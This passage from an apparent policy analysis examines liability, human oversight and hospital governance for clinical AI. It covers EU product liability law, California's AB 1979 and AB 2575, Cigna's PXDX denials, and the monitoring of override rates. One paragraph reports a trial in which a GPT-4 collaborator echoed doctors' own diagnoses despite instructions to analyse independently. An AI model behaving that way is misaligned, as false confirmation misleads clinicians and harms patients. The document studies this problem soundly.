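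A licensing board has good reason to concentrate on the doctor, because it decides who is fit to practise, but that doesn't mean the doctor should pay for every injury. The AMA and FSMB have since held a joint forum, and *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (2026) lists liability among the subjects of the forum's report.

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, because flaws in a "black box" are hard for a hospital to identify. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating devices that use generative AI. It also opposes post-sale monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk.

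Monitoring affects who learns of a defect and could act on it, although neither position directly concerns who should compensate patients. In the invented case, the hospital would know which patients turned out to have sepsis, while only the developer could compare results across many hospitals. They would need to share data to find the defect quickly. If nobody has to monitor, the developer can more easily say that it didn't know about the defect.

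New California laws will make hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, responsible for how AI behaves in patient care, according to Pitts and Hennessy (2026) in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws*.

### The European Union's new product law

The European Union has made it easier to sue developers. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces a directive from 1985 and keeps its rule of strict liability, under which a person injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The new directive also expressly counts software as a product, whether a hospital installs it or uses it over the internet. Companies that build AI into medical devices, apps or patient support programmes therefore have a manufacturer's liabilities, as Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) notes.

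A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A wrong answer alone does not make it defective. If a developer accurately describes its model as catching 80% of sepsis cases, one missed case is probably not a defect. An undisclosed fault that halves the model's risk estimate for every dialysis patient probably is one.

The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes each easier to prove when the developer holds the evidence. Once the patient has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the developer fails to comply, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously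 malfunctioned in ordinary use.

A further presumption helps the patient when a system is opaque. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The developer can then try to rebut the presumption. The directive's introductory text gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, along with cases where a claimant would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works internally.

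In the invented case, the family could ask for the developer's test results for dialysis patients. If the results showed that the network scored these patients at half the correct level, the family would not need to explain why it did so.

The developer also couldn't reduce what it owes the family by pointing out that the doctor and hospital made mistakes too. It could only seek a contribution from them afterwards. Contracts can't limit the developer's liability to the patient either. This differs greatly from American law, where a developer may escape liability by blaming the doctor's later decision.

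The directive does much less about the other two faults. National law still governs claims over a doctor's negligence or a hospital's choice of threshold. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI. A hospital may become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control. Retraining the model could count as a substantial modification, but moving a threshold within the range the developer provides probably would not.

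Developers also have a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict it. Developers of opaque systems may often try to use this defence. It should fail in the dialysis case, because an ordinary test would have revealed the error even if nobody could have predicted it from the network's weights.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The new rules apply only to products that reach the market or enter use after that date, so models already in hospitals generally stay under the old rules unless a later update changes them substantially. In a country that misses the deadline, a patient can't normally enforce the directive directly against a private company, so patients in different countries may have unequal protection for a while.

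### Four ways to pay for harm

| Model | Who pays | What it encourages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital (enterprise) liability | The hospital, including for doctors it doesn't employ | Careful buying, sensible thresholds and enough staff | The hospital can't repair the model itself |
| Strict developer liability | The developer of a defective product | Testing before sale and repairs afterwards | Hospitals have less reason to configure the system well |
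| No-fault compensation | A fund that taxes or levies support | Open reporting of errors | Nobody saves much by preventing harm, unless payments into the fund depend on safety |
| Safe harbour | Not the clinician or hospital, if they followed set steps | Completing those steps | Some patients get nothing, and the steps can become outdated |

The dialysis defect shows how these models change a developer's incentives. Suppose the defect injures ten patients a year, each injury costs $1 million, and preventing them all would cost the developer $4 million a year. If proof is so hard that only one patient in five wins, the developer expects to pay $2 million a year and saves money by leaving the defect alone. If easier proof lets three in five win, it expects to pay $6 million, and prevention becomes cheaper. The EU's presumptions could therefore improve safety without changing the size of any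 award.

If hospitals pay instead, the incentive is divided among them. If 100 hospitals use the model, each can expect to lose $100,000 a year on average from the defect, too little for any one of them to spend $4 million on it. They would have to act together or recover their losses from the developer, and a contract with a low cap on the developer's liability would prevent them from recovering those losses.

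Hospital liability works much better for thresholds and staffing, because the hospital can change both itself. It also gives patients one obvious defendant, which would help because, as Cohen told Medical Brief, the parties to a lawsuit over AI may blame one another. If the hospital had to pay first, the patient would already have the money while the hospital settled that dispute with the developer.

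New Zealand has run a no-fault scheme for accidents since the 1970s. Patients injured by treatment can claim without proving negligence, but in exchange they largely lose the right to sue for compensation. A similar fund for clinical AI would help patients whose injuries come from results that nobody chose or could have tested for. But if ten injuries cost the fund $10 million and 50 developers shared that equally, each would pay $200,000, so a developer that prevented all ten would save only $200,000. Charging developers according to past claims involving their software would restore most of the incentive to prevent injuries, though the fund would then have to decide whose software caused each one.

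A safe harbour protects clinicians or hospitals from liability if they follow specified steps. For instance, a doctor might have to examine the patient and use the system only for the kinds of patients it was tested on. The AMA's protection for using a product "as intended" resembles a safe harbour whose steps the developer writes. It would be better for independent experts to write them, since a developer gains from adding steps that busy doctors are likely to miss.

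These models can work together. The most sensible division seems to be to hold developers strictly liable for defects in their systems, and hospitals liable for thresholds, staffing and clinicians' mistakes. A narrow safe harbour could protect doctors from personal blame for defects they could not reasonably have noticed. The case for a no-fault fund is weaker until someone knows how many injuries the other rules would leave uncompensated.

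### Would protected doctors stop checking?

Doctors might check an AI system's answers less often if the law protected them from liability. Suppose the system is wrong in 20 of every 1,000 cases, doctors check 60% of its answers, and a check catches half of the errors. Doctors then catch six errors and miss 14. If legal protection lowers the share they check to 40%, they catch four and miss 16. But if moving liability to the developer also cuts the system's errors from 20 to 15, doctors catch three and miss 12. Patients in this example are safer than they were originally, with 12 missed errors instead of 14, even though doctors check less.

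Nobody has measured these effects for clinical AI. The experiments on automation bias can't measure them, because the doctors judged written cases and faced no risk of a lawsuit in any group. If anything, those experiments show how doctors behave when fully protected from lawsuits.

The best indirect evidence on whether doctors are careful mainly because of lawsuits comes from American military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue over negligent care but relatives treated there could. The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found suggestive evidence that this immunity reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. That weakens the fear that doctors would become careless without the threat of lawsuits. But the study concerned ordinary medicine, and doctors may more easily neglect the duller work of checking a machine that is usually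 right.

This is a reason to keep the protection narrow. Doctors still have a reason to look at the patient if they remain responsible when the AI's output obviously contradicts what they can see at the bedside. Protecting them from responsibility for hidden defects removes no useful incentive, because checking wouldn't have revealed those defects.

### Would developers withdraw useful tools?

A developer may pay for the injuries its product causes but doesn't collect the value of the injuries it prevents. Suppose a model prevents $100 million of harm a year and causes $10 million through defects, while hospitals pay $8 million for it. If the developer had to pay for all the harm the defects caused, it would withdraw the model unless it could fix them or charge more. Withdrawing the model would leave patients much worse off.

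Something similar happened with American vaccines in the 1980s, when lawsuits led several manufacturers to leave the market. Congress responded with a no-fault programme, funded by a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents.

The danger is smaller if developers pay only for defects, as in the EU, and not for every wrong answer. Hospitals should also be willing to pay more for a model this valuable, as long as they can see its benefits. Small companies have a more serious problem, because they may struggle to afford the insurance that the AMA wants to make compulsory. Insurers can't easily price a new product with no claims history, and the requirement could leave hospitals with fewer vendors. Lawmakers could base the required cover on how much harm a product could do, so that a note-writing tool needs less than a system that doses drugs.

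### Can hospitals judge what they buy?

Holding hospitals liable assumes that they can tell a good system from a bad one, but small hospitals often can't do this from their own records. If a model catches 80% of sepsis cases overall, a hospital that tests it on ten cases has about a one in eight chance of seeing it catch six or fewer. A model that catches only 60% overall has about a one in six chance of catching eight or more. With so few cases, a hospital could easily reject the better model and buy the worse one.

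A larger hospital with several hundred cases could tell these models apart, but might still have too few dialysis patients to discover the defect in the invented case. The disclosure of limitations and performance data that the AMA demands from vendors would therefore help hospitals as well as doctors, especially if vendors had to report results for separate groups of patients. A hospital that ignored those figures would deserve much of the blame, but a vendor that withheld them should bear the loss.

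## Does giving clinicians the final say keep them in control?

Laws and hospital policies often address the risks of clinical AI by giving a clinician the final say. This protects the clinician's formal authority, but effective authority depends on whether the clinician could realistically reach a different answer and act on it. A doctor with ten seconds to review an alert has the same formal authority as one with ten minutes, but little opportunity to assess the alert and disagree with it.

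### What a real review requires

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person overseeing an AI system needs four things to reduce its risks: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, enough self-control to carry out a decision, and the intention to do the job properly. They also treat the first three as conditions for moral responsibility. On this view, a clinician who lacked any of those three doesn't deserve the blame for a failed review.

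In a hospital, these conditions come down to practical things that managers can provide or withhold.

| What the clinician needs | What it makes possible | How a workplace can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Examining the patient before acting | Booking a patient every ten minutes |
| Independent information | Comparing the output with something the system did not produce | Showing the AI summary but not the full record |
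| Competence | Recognising a wrong answer | Letting trainees rely on the system before they have learned the task |
| Power to override | Changing the patient's care | Making the system's recommendation compulsory |
| Safety from punishment | Disagreeing when it is inconvenient | Questioning every override but no acceptance |

Clinicians can be punished in subtle ways for overriding an AI system. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, point out that an override may take up staff time and require extra tests, so a clinic may penalise clinicians for overrides that the software allows. Sterz and colleagues add that people who must file a report after each override may accept an output because they fear they can't explain their disagreement well enough. A hospital that wants written reasons for overrides should therefore also ask for reasons, at least sometimes,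 when doctors agree with the system.

A weakness in any one of these conditions limits the value of the others. If a doctor has time to review 80% of outputs, notices 60% of the errors in those, and acts on 90% of the errors noticed, the doctor stops about 43% of all errors (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9). A law that guaranteed the right to override might raise the 90% to 100%, but the doctor would still stop only 48%.

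Omeljančiuk and colleagues want "meaningful human control" in medicine, a term best known from debates about autonomous weapons. They would forbid employers to force clinicians to follow an automated pathway, and would also give clinicians authority over which tools a hospital selects. Authority over selection matters because the final say covers only what reaches the clinician, who can't overrule a threshold that kept an alert from appearing.

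### Green's critique

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. An organisation can easily satisfy a rule against solely automated decisions by having someone approve every output. The seven stricter policies don't define "meaningful", but they suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

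Green's main objection is that people oversee algorithms badly. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants, and they were often harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same risk score. Police officers in London judged three times as many facial-recognition matches correct as actually were. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. The task itself is also odd, since organisations often buy an algorithm because it outperforms their staff and then rely on the same staff to catch its mistakes.

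He also argues that oversight policies do harm when they fail, because they make a poor algorithm look safe and shift the blame to the person who used it. An agency can praise the algorithm for being more accurate than people, then point to human review when someone complains. In this case, the policy meant to protect people helps create the moral crumple zone.

To detect rubber-stamping, some official guidance treats a decision as automated if the reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. Green thinks this is a mistake, and the arithmetic supports him. If a system is right in 95% of cases, a perfect reviewer agrees with it in 95% of cases. A reviewer required to disagree in 15% of cases would have to reject a correct answer in at least 10%. If an agency expects reviewers to override an algorithm often, Green says, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

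His conclusion that people generally can't oversee algorithms is too strong for medicine. A judge who reads a risk score can't check whether the defendant will reoffend, but a radiologist can look at the scan. Even so, clinicians working with AI often do worse than the AI alone, so a hospital can't assume that human review makes a system safer.

Green proposes instead to move most of the scrutiny from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show by experiment that staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. For decisions that need little discretion, Green would let a trustworthy algorithm do most of the deciding, since too much human involvement could make the results worse. Reading retinal photographs might qualify, but deciding whether a frail patient should have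 surgery would not. It seems practical to ask hospitals for evidence that their reviewers can catch errors, but not to hold a public vote on every algorithm they buy.

### Signing in 1.2 seconds

In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had refused claims in bulk. A system called PXDX checked each test or procedure against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would cover it. When the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, a company doctor could sign the refusal without opening the patient's file. Internal documents showed that Cigna doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

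Together, those reviews took about 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months' work for more than 70 full-time doctors. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, said that reviewing each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more doctors.

One of the refusals was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer who read the records found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. One case can't show how many of the 300,000 refusals were wrong, and few patients would have found out if theirs was, since Cigna expected only 5% of them to appeal.

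Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews denied nobody care because they took place after treatment. That is true of the test in question, but a patient who has to pay $350 for one test may decline the next.

Cigna members are still suing the company, alleging that it unlawfully used an automated tool to deny their claims. On 30 October 2026, they asked a federal court in California to let them sue as a class of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026).

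PXDX was a simple matching list, so opacity was not the problem. A doctor could have understood the rule perfectly and still lacked the patient's record and the time to read it, so making such a system explainable would not have improved the review.

The case also shows the limits of laws against fully automated coverage denials. In 2026, eight states passed laws that restrict insurers from refusing or cutting coverage on the word of software alone, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026). These laws should stop insurers from denying coverage with no human involved. But doctors signed Cigna's denials, and UnitedHealth says that only physicians issue its denials. Many states already required a doctor to review such denials when Cigna was using PXDX. The new laws will achieve little more unless regulators also check what the reviewer read and for how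 long.

### What California signed and what it vetoed

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Assembly Bill (AB) 1979 and vetoed another bill about clinicians' independence from AI. AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices to take "reasonable steps" to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care. It also bars them from using AI to perform licensed clinical work on its own or to direct unlicensed staff in doing it, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a law firm's summary. Violations count as unprofessional conduct, which the state's medical and other professional boards can punish.

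The main duty became weaker on its way through the legislature.

| Version of AB 1979 | What a hospital would have had to do |
|---|---|
| Before the April amendments | Not use AI to replace a clinician's professional judgment |
| 23 April | Ensure that no clinical decision rests solely on a system's output, and that a clinician exercises independent judgment when approving a decision based on it |
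| 2 July | Take reasonable steps to ensure that a clinician "retains the ability" to exercise independent judgment |

If a hurried doctor approved an output without thinking, the hospital could have broken the law under the April version, but under the July version it might comply by showing that the doctor was free to disagree. Summaries of the signed law differ on this point. Holland & Knight writes that the clinician must exercise independent judgment, while the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) says that clinicians "can use their own professional judgment". The difference matters because Cigna's doctors, too, could presumably have opened a file.

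The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of the April version also lists civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, but its *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of the July version does not. The July version did add a ban on AI independently performing licensed clinical work, which made the bill stricter in that respect.

The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979, and labour and consumer groups supported it. Its author, Assembly Member Bonta, argued that technology should assist clinicians, not replace them. She cited the experiment in which a deliberately biased model made clinicians less accurate, and acknowledged that a human in the loop is "not a panacea". The experiment is a weak argument for relying on clinicians' judgment to catch biased models, though it is a good argument against the models themselves.

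The opponents included hospital and business groups, the health system Kaiser Permanente, and Epic. Many said they would drop their opposition if legislators amended the bill, and the medical board says the April changes responded to objections to the original ban. One practical reason for softer wording was that the April text counted patient education and handover notes as clinical decisions, so a strict duty could have slowed a lot of low-risk work. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, was listed as an opponent in April but not in July.

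AB 2575, which was vetoed, dealt with what happens when clinicians disagree with the software, or don't disagree when they should. Its author, Assembly Member Ortega, argued that employers press health workers to defer to AI systems that may be wrong, and that the workers then risk being blamed when the advice fails. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the April version would have required employers to give staff a detailed written notice about each system, including its inputs, limitations and validation, at least 90 days before its first use.

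A coalition of health care and business organisations wrote in March that the bill would "bury clinicians in unworkable disclosure requirements", create perverse liability incentives and reduce patients' access to useful technology. Legislators then cut back the notice. The June text of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) let staff request a list of the systems in use, with a summary of each, and required employers to remind staff every year that they could request it. It no longer required employers to tell staff that they could override a system.

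The June text also barred employers from punishing workers "based solely on" overriding or relying on a system's output. Workers still had to meet the standard of care, so a hospital could have disciplined a nurse who carelessly dismissed good warnings.

AB 2575's liability clause would have stopped developers and hospitals from arguing that a clinician's failure to override was a superseding cause that ended their own liability, though they could still have argued that the clinician shared the fault. In the invented dialysis case, the developer could not have escaped liability by pointing to the doctor's mistake, but a jury could have assigned the doctor part of the blame. That seems fair. California already stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Without AB 2575, a developer there can still try to avoid liability by blaming the doctor who didn't overrule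 the software.

Holland & Knight reports that Newsom objected that the "solely based on" standard was impractical and that the Labor Commissioner, who would have handled complaints, lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards. Both objections have some force, because an employer can nearly always find a second reason to discipline someone, and the commissioner would often have had to decide whether an override was good medicine. But legislators could instead forbid punishment when the override was a substantial reason for it, and let a medical panel settle the clinical question.

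Neither objection applies to the liability clause. Azra Bihorac, in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), notes that the veto message does not discuss the clause, so Newsom's view of it is unknown. He praised the bill's goals and urged the legislature to return to them.

The governor's office announced the signed laws under the heading "Empowering doctors to make the final call". AB 1979 does support the power to override, but clinicians didn't get the protection from punishment that would make it safer to use. Another new law, Senate Bill (SB) 947, gives them a little from July 2027, because employers won't be able to discipline or dismiss workers on the basis of software output alone. That could help a nurse whom an automated productivity score marks as slow, but not one whose manager dislikes her overrides. (SB 503, signed the same day, deals with bias.)

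### The European rules and their delay

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between developers and deployers. Article 14 requires developers to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, usually the hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

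Article 14 demands more than the EU's older data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a supervisor who monitors the system and steps in when needed may protect people better than someone who rubber-stamps every decision, which provides no meaningful oversight. So Article 14 does not necessarily require a clinician to approve each output.

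The Act covers most of the conditions in the table above, but some only loosely. It doesn't mention punishment for overrides, though a court might decide that someone who fears dismissal lacks real authority. "Support" could include enough time or just mean a telephone helpline. Sterz and colleagues also criticise Article 14 for omitting the system's inputs. A doctor may interpret a sepsis score correctly without knowing that the record behind it lacks a blood test.

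Knowing about automation bias is also a weak safeguard against it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Even the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial did worse when the advice was wrong.

None of this binds hospitals yet, because in 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* describes a gap that lasts until late 2027, but the gap will probably last longer for medical devices. The European Commission's proposal for the delay set final dates of 2 December 2027 for a list of high-risk uses that includes emergency triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most high-risk clinical software is in the second group, so August 2028 is the safer date for hospitals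 to plan around.

### Should the clinician or the AI go first?

A hospital can protect independent judgment without waiting for a law, for example by having clinicians commit to a view before they see the AI's answer. Green considers this promising, as do Sterz and colleagues. Clinicians who see the answer first may look mainly for evidence that fits it, which psychologists call anchoring.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the order in which doctors and AI give their views. They gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour, with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator. In one group, 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 doctors answered first, pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and could then revise them. The AI also listed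 where its view and the doctor's agreed and disagreed.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI (the first answers of the clinician-first group) | 75% |
| Clinician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then clinician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors scored higher with AI, in either order, than without it. The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance, as the confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of clinician-first to 7.6 points in favour of AI-first. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, with an interval from 1.1 to 16. The trial therefore does not support the idea that doctors diagnose better if they commit to a view first.

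It doesn't refute the idea either, because the AI was usually right, which favours whichever order makes doctors defer more. Testing independent judgment requires planting errors in the AI's advice, as the trial in Pakistan did, and this trial had none. The clinician-first group shows that advice can do harm even when it is good on average. After seeing the AI's analysis, doctors improved their diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

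More surprisingly, the AI anchored on the doctors' diagnoses, even though it had instructions to analyse each case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, its list of possible diagnoses included all three of the doctor's own in 48% of the clinician-first cases, compared with 3% of the AI-first cases. A doctor who asks for a second opinion this way may therefore see their own diagnoses repeated.

An AI that echoes the doctor is dangerous because doctors tend to accept agreement uncritically. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite research by Rosenbacke and others estimating that this "false confirmation" produces errors in 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system are. The AI's explanations did not help much. In the radiology workflow that *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes, disagreement between the radiologist and the AI triggers closer scrutiny.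 That is sensible, but it can't catch mistakes they both make, and there will be more of those if the AI copies the radiologist's view.

The remedy, in principle, is for the software to analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer, hide its own answer until the doctor has committed to one, and then show both. This would make the two opinions independent, which neither group in the trial achieved. It would also record how often the AI changed the doctor's mind and whether the change was right, which a count of overrides can't show.

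### What independent review costs

Doctors took an average of 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 seconds when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. Among doctors who followed the instructions, the gap was 92 seconds. For a doctor who handles 40 AI outputs in a shift, an extra 92 seconds each would add about an hour. If a hospital requires independent review without providing that hour, doctors will probably sign off on the outputs without reviewing them independently.

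Independent review can also make decisions worse, because reviewers sometimes reject correct advice. If a system is wrong in a share e of cases, and reviewers correct a share c of its wrong answers but overturn a share w of its right ones, review improves accuracy only when ec > (1 − e)w, or

e > w/(w + c)

If reviewers correct 60% of the system's mistakes (c) and change 2% of its right answers to wrong ones (w), review helps only when the system is wrong more than 3.2% of the time. A system with a 5% error rate makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases. Reviewers correct 30 of these but change 19 right answers to wrong ones, for a net gain of 11 correct decisions. If review takes 90 seconds a case, the total is 25 hours, or more than two hours for each additional correct decision. If the system's error rate is 2%, reviewers correct 12 mistakes and introduce about 20, so patients would be better off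 without the review.

This calculation counts every error equally. A missed case of sepsis does much more harm than an unnecessary blood test, so review may be worthwhile below 3.2% if it mostly catches dangerous mistakes. The calculation also leaves out patients' values. Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that clinicians have a duty to use an accurate tool but not to defer to it, because someone still has to decide whether the recommended treatment suits this patient. They are right, but that is a reason to spend time on the patient's wishes, which a doctor can do without repeating every calculation the system has made.

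Clinicians therefore make the best use of limited time by independently reviewing cases where the system is most often wrong or where a mistake would do most harm. The sepsis treatment model, for instance, lost its advantage among patients with several failing organ systems, so doctors should form their own view of those patients first. Sterz and colleagues describe a system that produces a set of possible answers with a known probability of containing the right one. If the set has one answer, the system proceeds, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For some tasks, this arrangement was more accurate than letting people choose any answer. Clinicians would still need to review a random sample of the cases the system handles alone, because it can be confident and wrong.

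## What can a hospital do to govern these systems?

A hospital can often change an AI system's alert threshold, software version and contract, which a clinician reviewing one output at a time can't do. The hospital can therefore make some of the decisions that developers and sponsors would otherwise make.

Suppose an emergency department wants a sepsis model. The table covers the process from the initial request to the model's possible shutdown.

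| Step | Who should decide | Evidence they need | Authority the hospital recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Clinicians who have the problem | How many patients they now treat late | The choice of problem, from the vendor |
| Conflict-of-interest check | Someone with no stake in the purchase | Who else pays the vendor, and what the hospital would gain | Influence over care, from sponsors |
| Contract | Purchasing staff, with a committee veto | Test results by patient group, and the vendor's update policy | Control over changes, from the developer |
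| Local validation | Data staff, who report to the committee | A trial run on the hospital's own patients | The judgement of accuracy, from the developer |
| Threshold | Committee, including nurses and patients | Missed cases and false alarms at each setting | The value judgement, from whoever chose the default |
| Training | Medical and nursing heads | Whether staff spot planted errors in practice cases | The ability to disagree, from the software |
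| Launch | The system's named owner | Results from the first ward | The pace of adoption, from the sales timetable |
| Monitoring | Owner, with committee review | Logs and patient outcomes | Control over changes that nobody chose |
| Suspension | A senior clinician on duty | Limits agreed in advance | The power to stop |

### Before the hospital signs

A useful request describes a problem rather than naming a product. If 200 patients a year develop sepsis and 30 of them get antibiotics late, an alert can speed up treatment for at most those 30, even if it flags all 200.

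Whoever checks for conflicts of interest has to find out who else pays the vendor, which is what Practice Fusion's customers needed to know about its opioid alert. They should also ask whether any hospital staff consult for the vendor or hold its shares.

Some hospitals then score the risk. Joel Klein, a senior executive at Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey group of 18 hospitals, suggests that clinicians rate their unease about a tool from zero to three and that the hospital total the ratings, according to TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification*. Totals make tools easy to compare, but they can hide the most important objection. If one pharmacist in a group of 20 gives a dosing tool a three because it ignores kidney function, the total barely rises.

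The hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), suggests asking vendors how they tested a tool, how they evaluated bias, and whether they will tune or validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. *Clinical Domain*, a handbook chapter for academic hospitals, adds that the contract should provide for monitoring, and for recalibration if performance falls below an agreed level.

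Several other contract terms seem worth demanding. The vendor should announce each update early enough for the hospital to test it, and let the hospital delay the update or return to the old version. The vendor should also give the hospital every score, including those too low to trigger an alert, and disclose any payment from a company that could profit from the system's advice. The hospital should also try to raise the usual cap on the developer's liability, at least for defects the developer knew about. Klein says his group forbids vendors from using patient data for their own benefit unless they can show how sharing it would improve patients' care.

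A small hospital may get none of this from an AI vendor that also runs its records system, because switching vendors would cost far more than any one AI tool is worth.

### From trial run to launch

During local validation, a hospital can run the model silently, logging its scores without showing them to clinicians. This protects patients from an untested system and gives a cleaner result, because early treatment prompted by a correct alert can make the alert look like a false alarm. But a silent run can't show how staff will respond. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of legal and governance problems, therefore recommends testing the whole pathway, including clinicians' responses and patients' outcomes, and having a plan for returning to the old arrangement.

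The committee can use the silent run to choose a threshold. It should record in its minutes the trade-off it has accepted, for example 11 false alarms for each extra patient found. A nurse who will answer the alarms and a patient who might be missed are at least as qualified to judge that trade-off as a data scientist.

Training should include practice cases in which the system is wrong. But the Pakistani trial showed that a hospital can't treat a completed course as proof that staff will catch mistakes.

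If the hospital plans to start with a few wards anyway, it can choose the order of the wards at random. It can then fairly compare patient outcomes in wards using the system with outcomes in wards still waiting for it, for little more than the cost of collecting the data.

### The committee and the owner

*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* combined the recommendations of published frameworks, which commonly call for a committee of data scientists, AI developers, clinicians, ethical and legal experts, and patients. A vendor's developers should give evidence to such a committee but not vote. *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence* argues for including nurses, and cites Duke Health, whose oversight framework has checkpoints throughout a tool's life. Nurses often receive the alerts, so they may notice a fault long before it appears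 in a quarterly report.

A committee that meets once a month can't monitor a system that runs day and night, so each system needs a named owner who reads the logs, answers complaints and brings proposed changes to the committee. In a 2024 federal survey, 66% of American hospitals with predictive AI had a dedicated committee or task force accountable for evaluating it (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*). A quarter of the hospitals named four accountable groups. Having several groups can help, but each may assume that another is monitoring the system.

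### Small changes to a working system

After launch, staff can alter a system's behaviour through settings that seem routine. Many hospitals, for example, temporarily mute repeated sepsis alerts to spare nurses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* simulated muting with Epic's second model at one regional health system, and the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. The researchers think the likely reason is that patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, which then silences the alerts that would have come at the right time. A locally trained version would probably do better than the general Epic version they tested, but muting would still carry this risk.

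A hospital can control such changes by keeping a short written record of who asked for each change, what they expect it to do, who approved it and when someone will check the result. The same rule should cover thresholds, software versions and the hidden instructions to a language model. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that about half of the hospitals with AI used some they had developed themselves. The researchers think this mostly means modifying commercial products, for example by rewriting prompts. Many hospitals may therefore be making design decisions without thinking of themselves as developers.

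An update also makes earlier test results less reliable. The hospital can rerun a fixed set of old cases to see whether known failures have returned, but those cases may no longer resemble its patients. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that if a hospital uses one AI to judge another's output, an update to the judge can change the results too. The paper recommends that clinicians review fresh cases alongside the fixed ones, including some that the judge rejected.

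### What override logs can reveal

Clinicians override a model more often when they notice it getting worse, but if they have stopped checking, the override rate can stay flat while patients come to harm. The figures below are invented.

| Per 1,000 recommendations | At launch | Model worsens, staff notice | Model worsens, staff stop checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 150 | 150 |
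| Wrong ones that staff override | 30 | 90 | 40 |
| Right ones that staff override | 20 | 17 | 10 |
| Override rate | 5% | 10.7% | 5% |
| Wrong ones that staff accept | 20 | 60 | 110 |

A committee that saw only the override rate would investigate the ward where staff were paying attention. It would see no change since launch in the ward where staff had stopped checking, although they now accept more than five times as many wrong recommendations.

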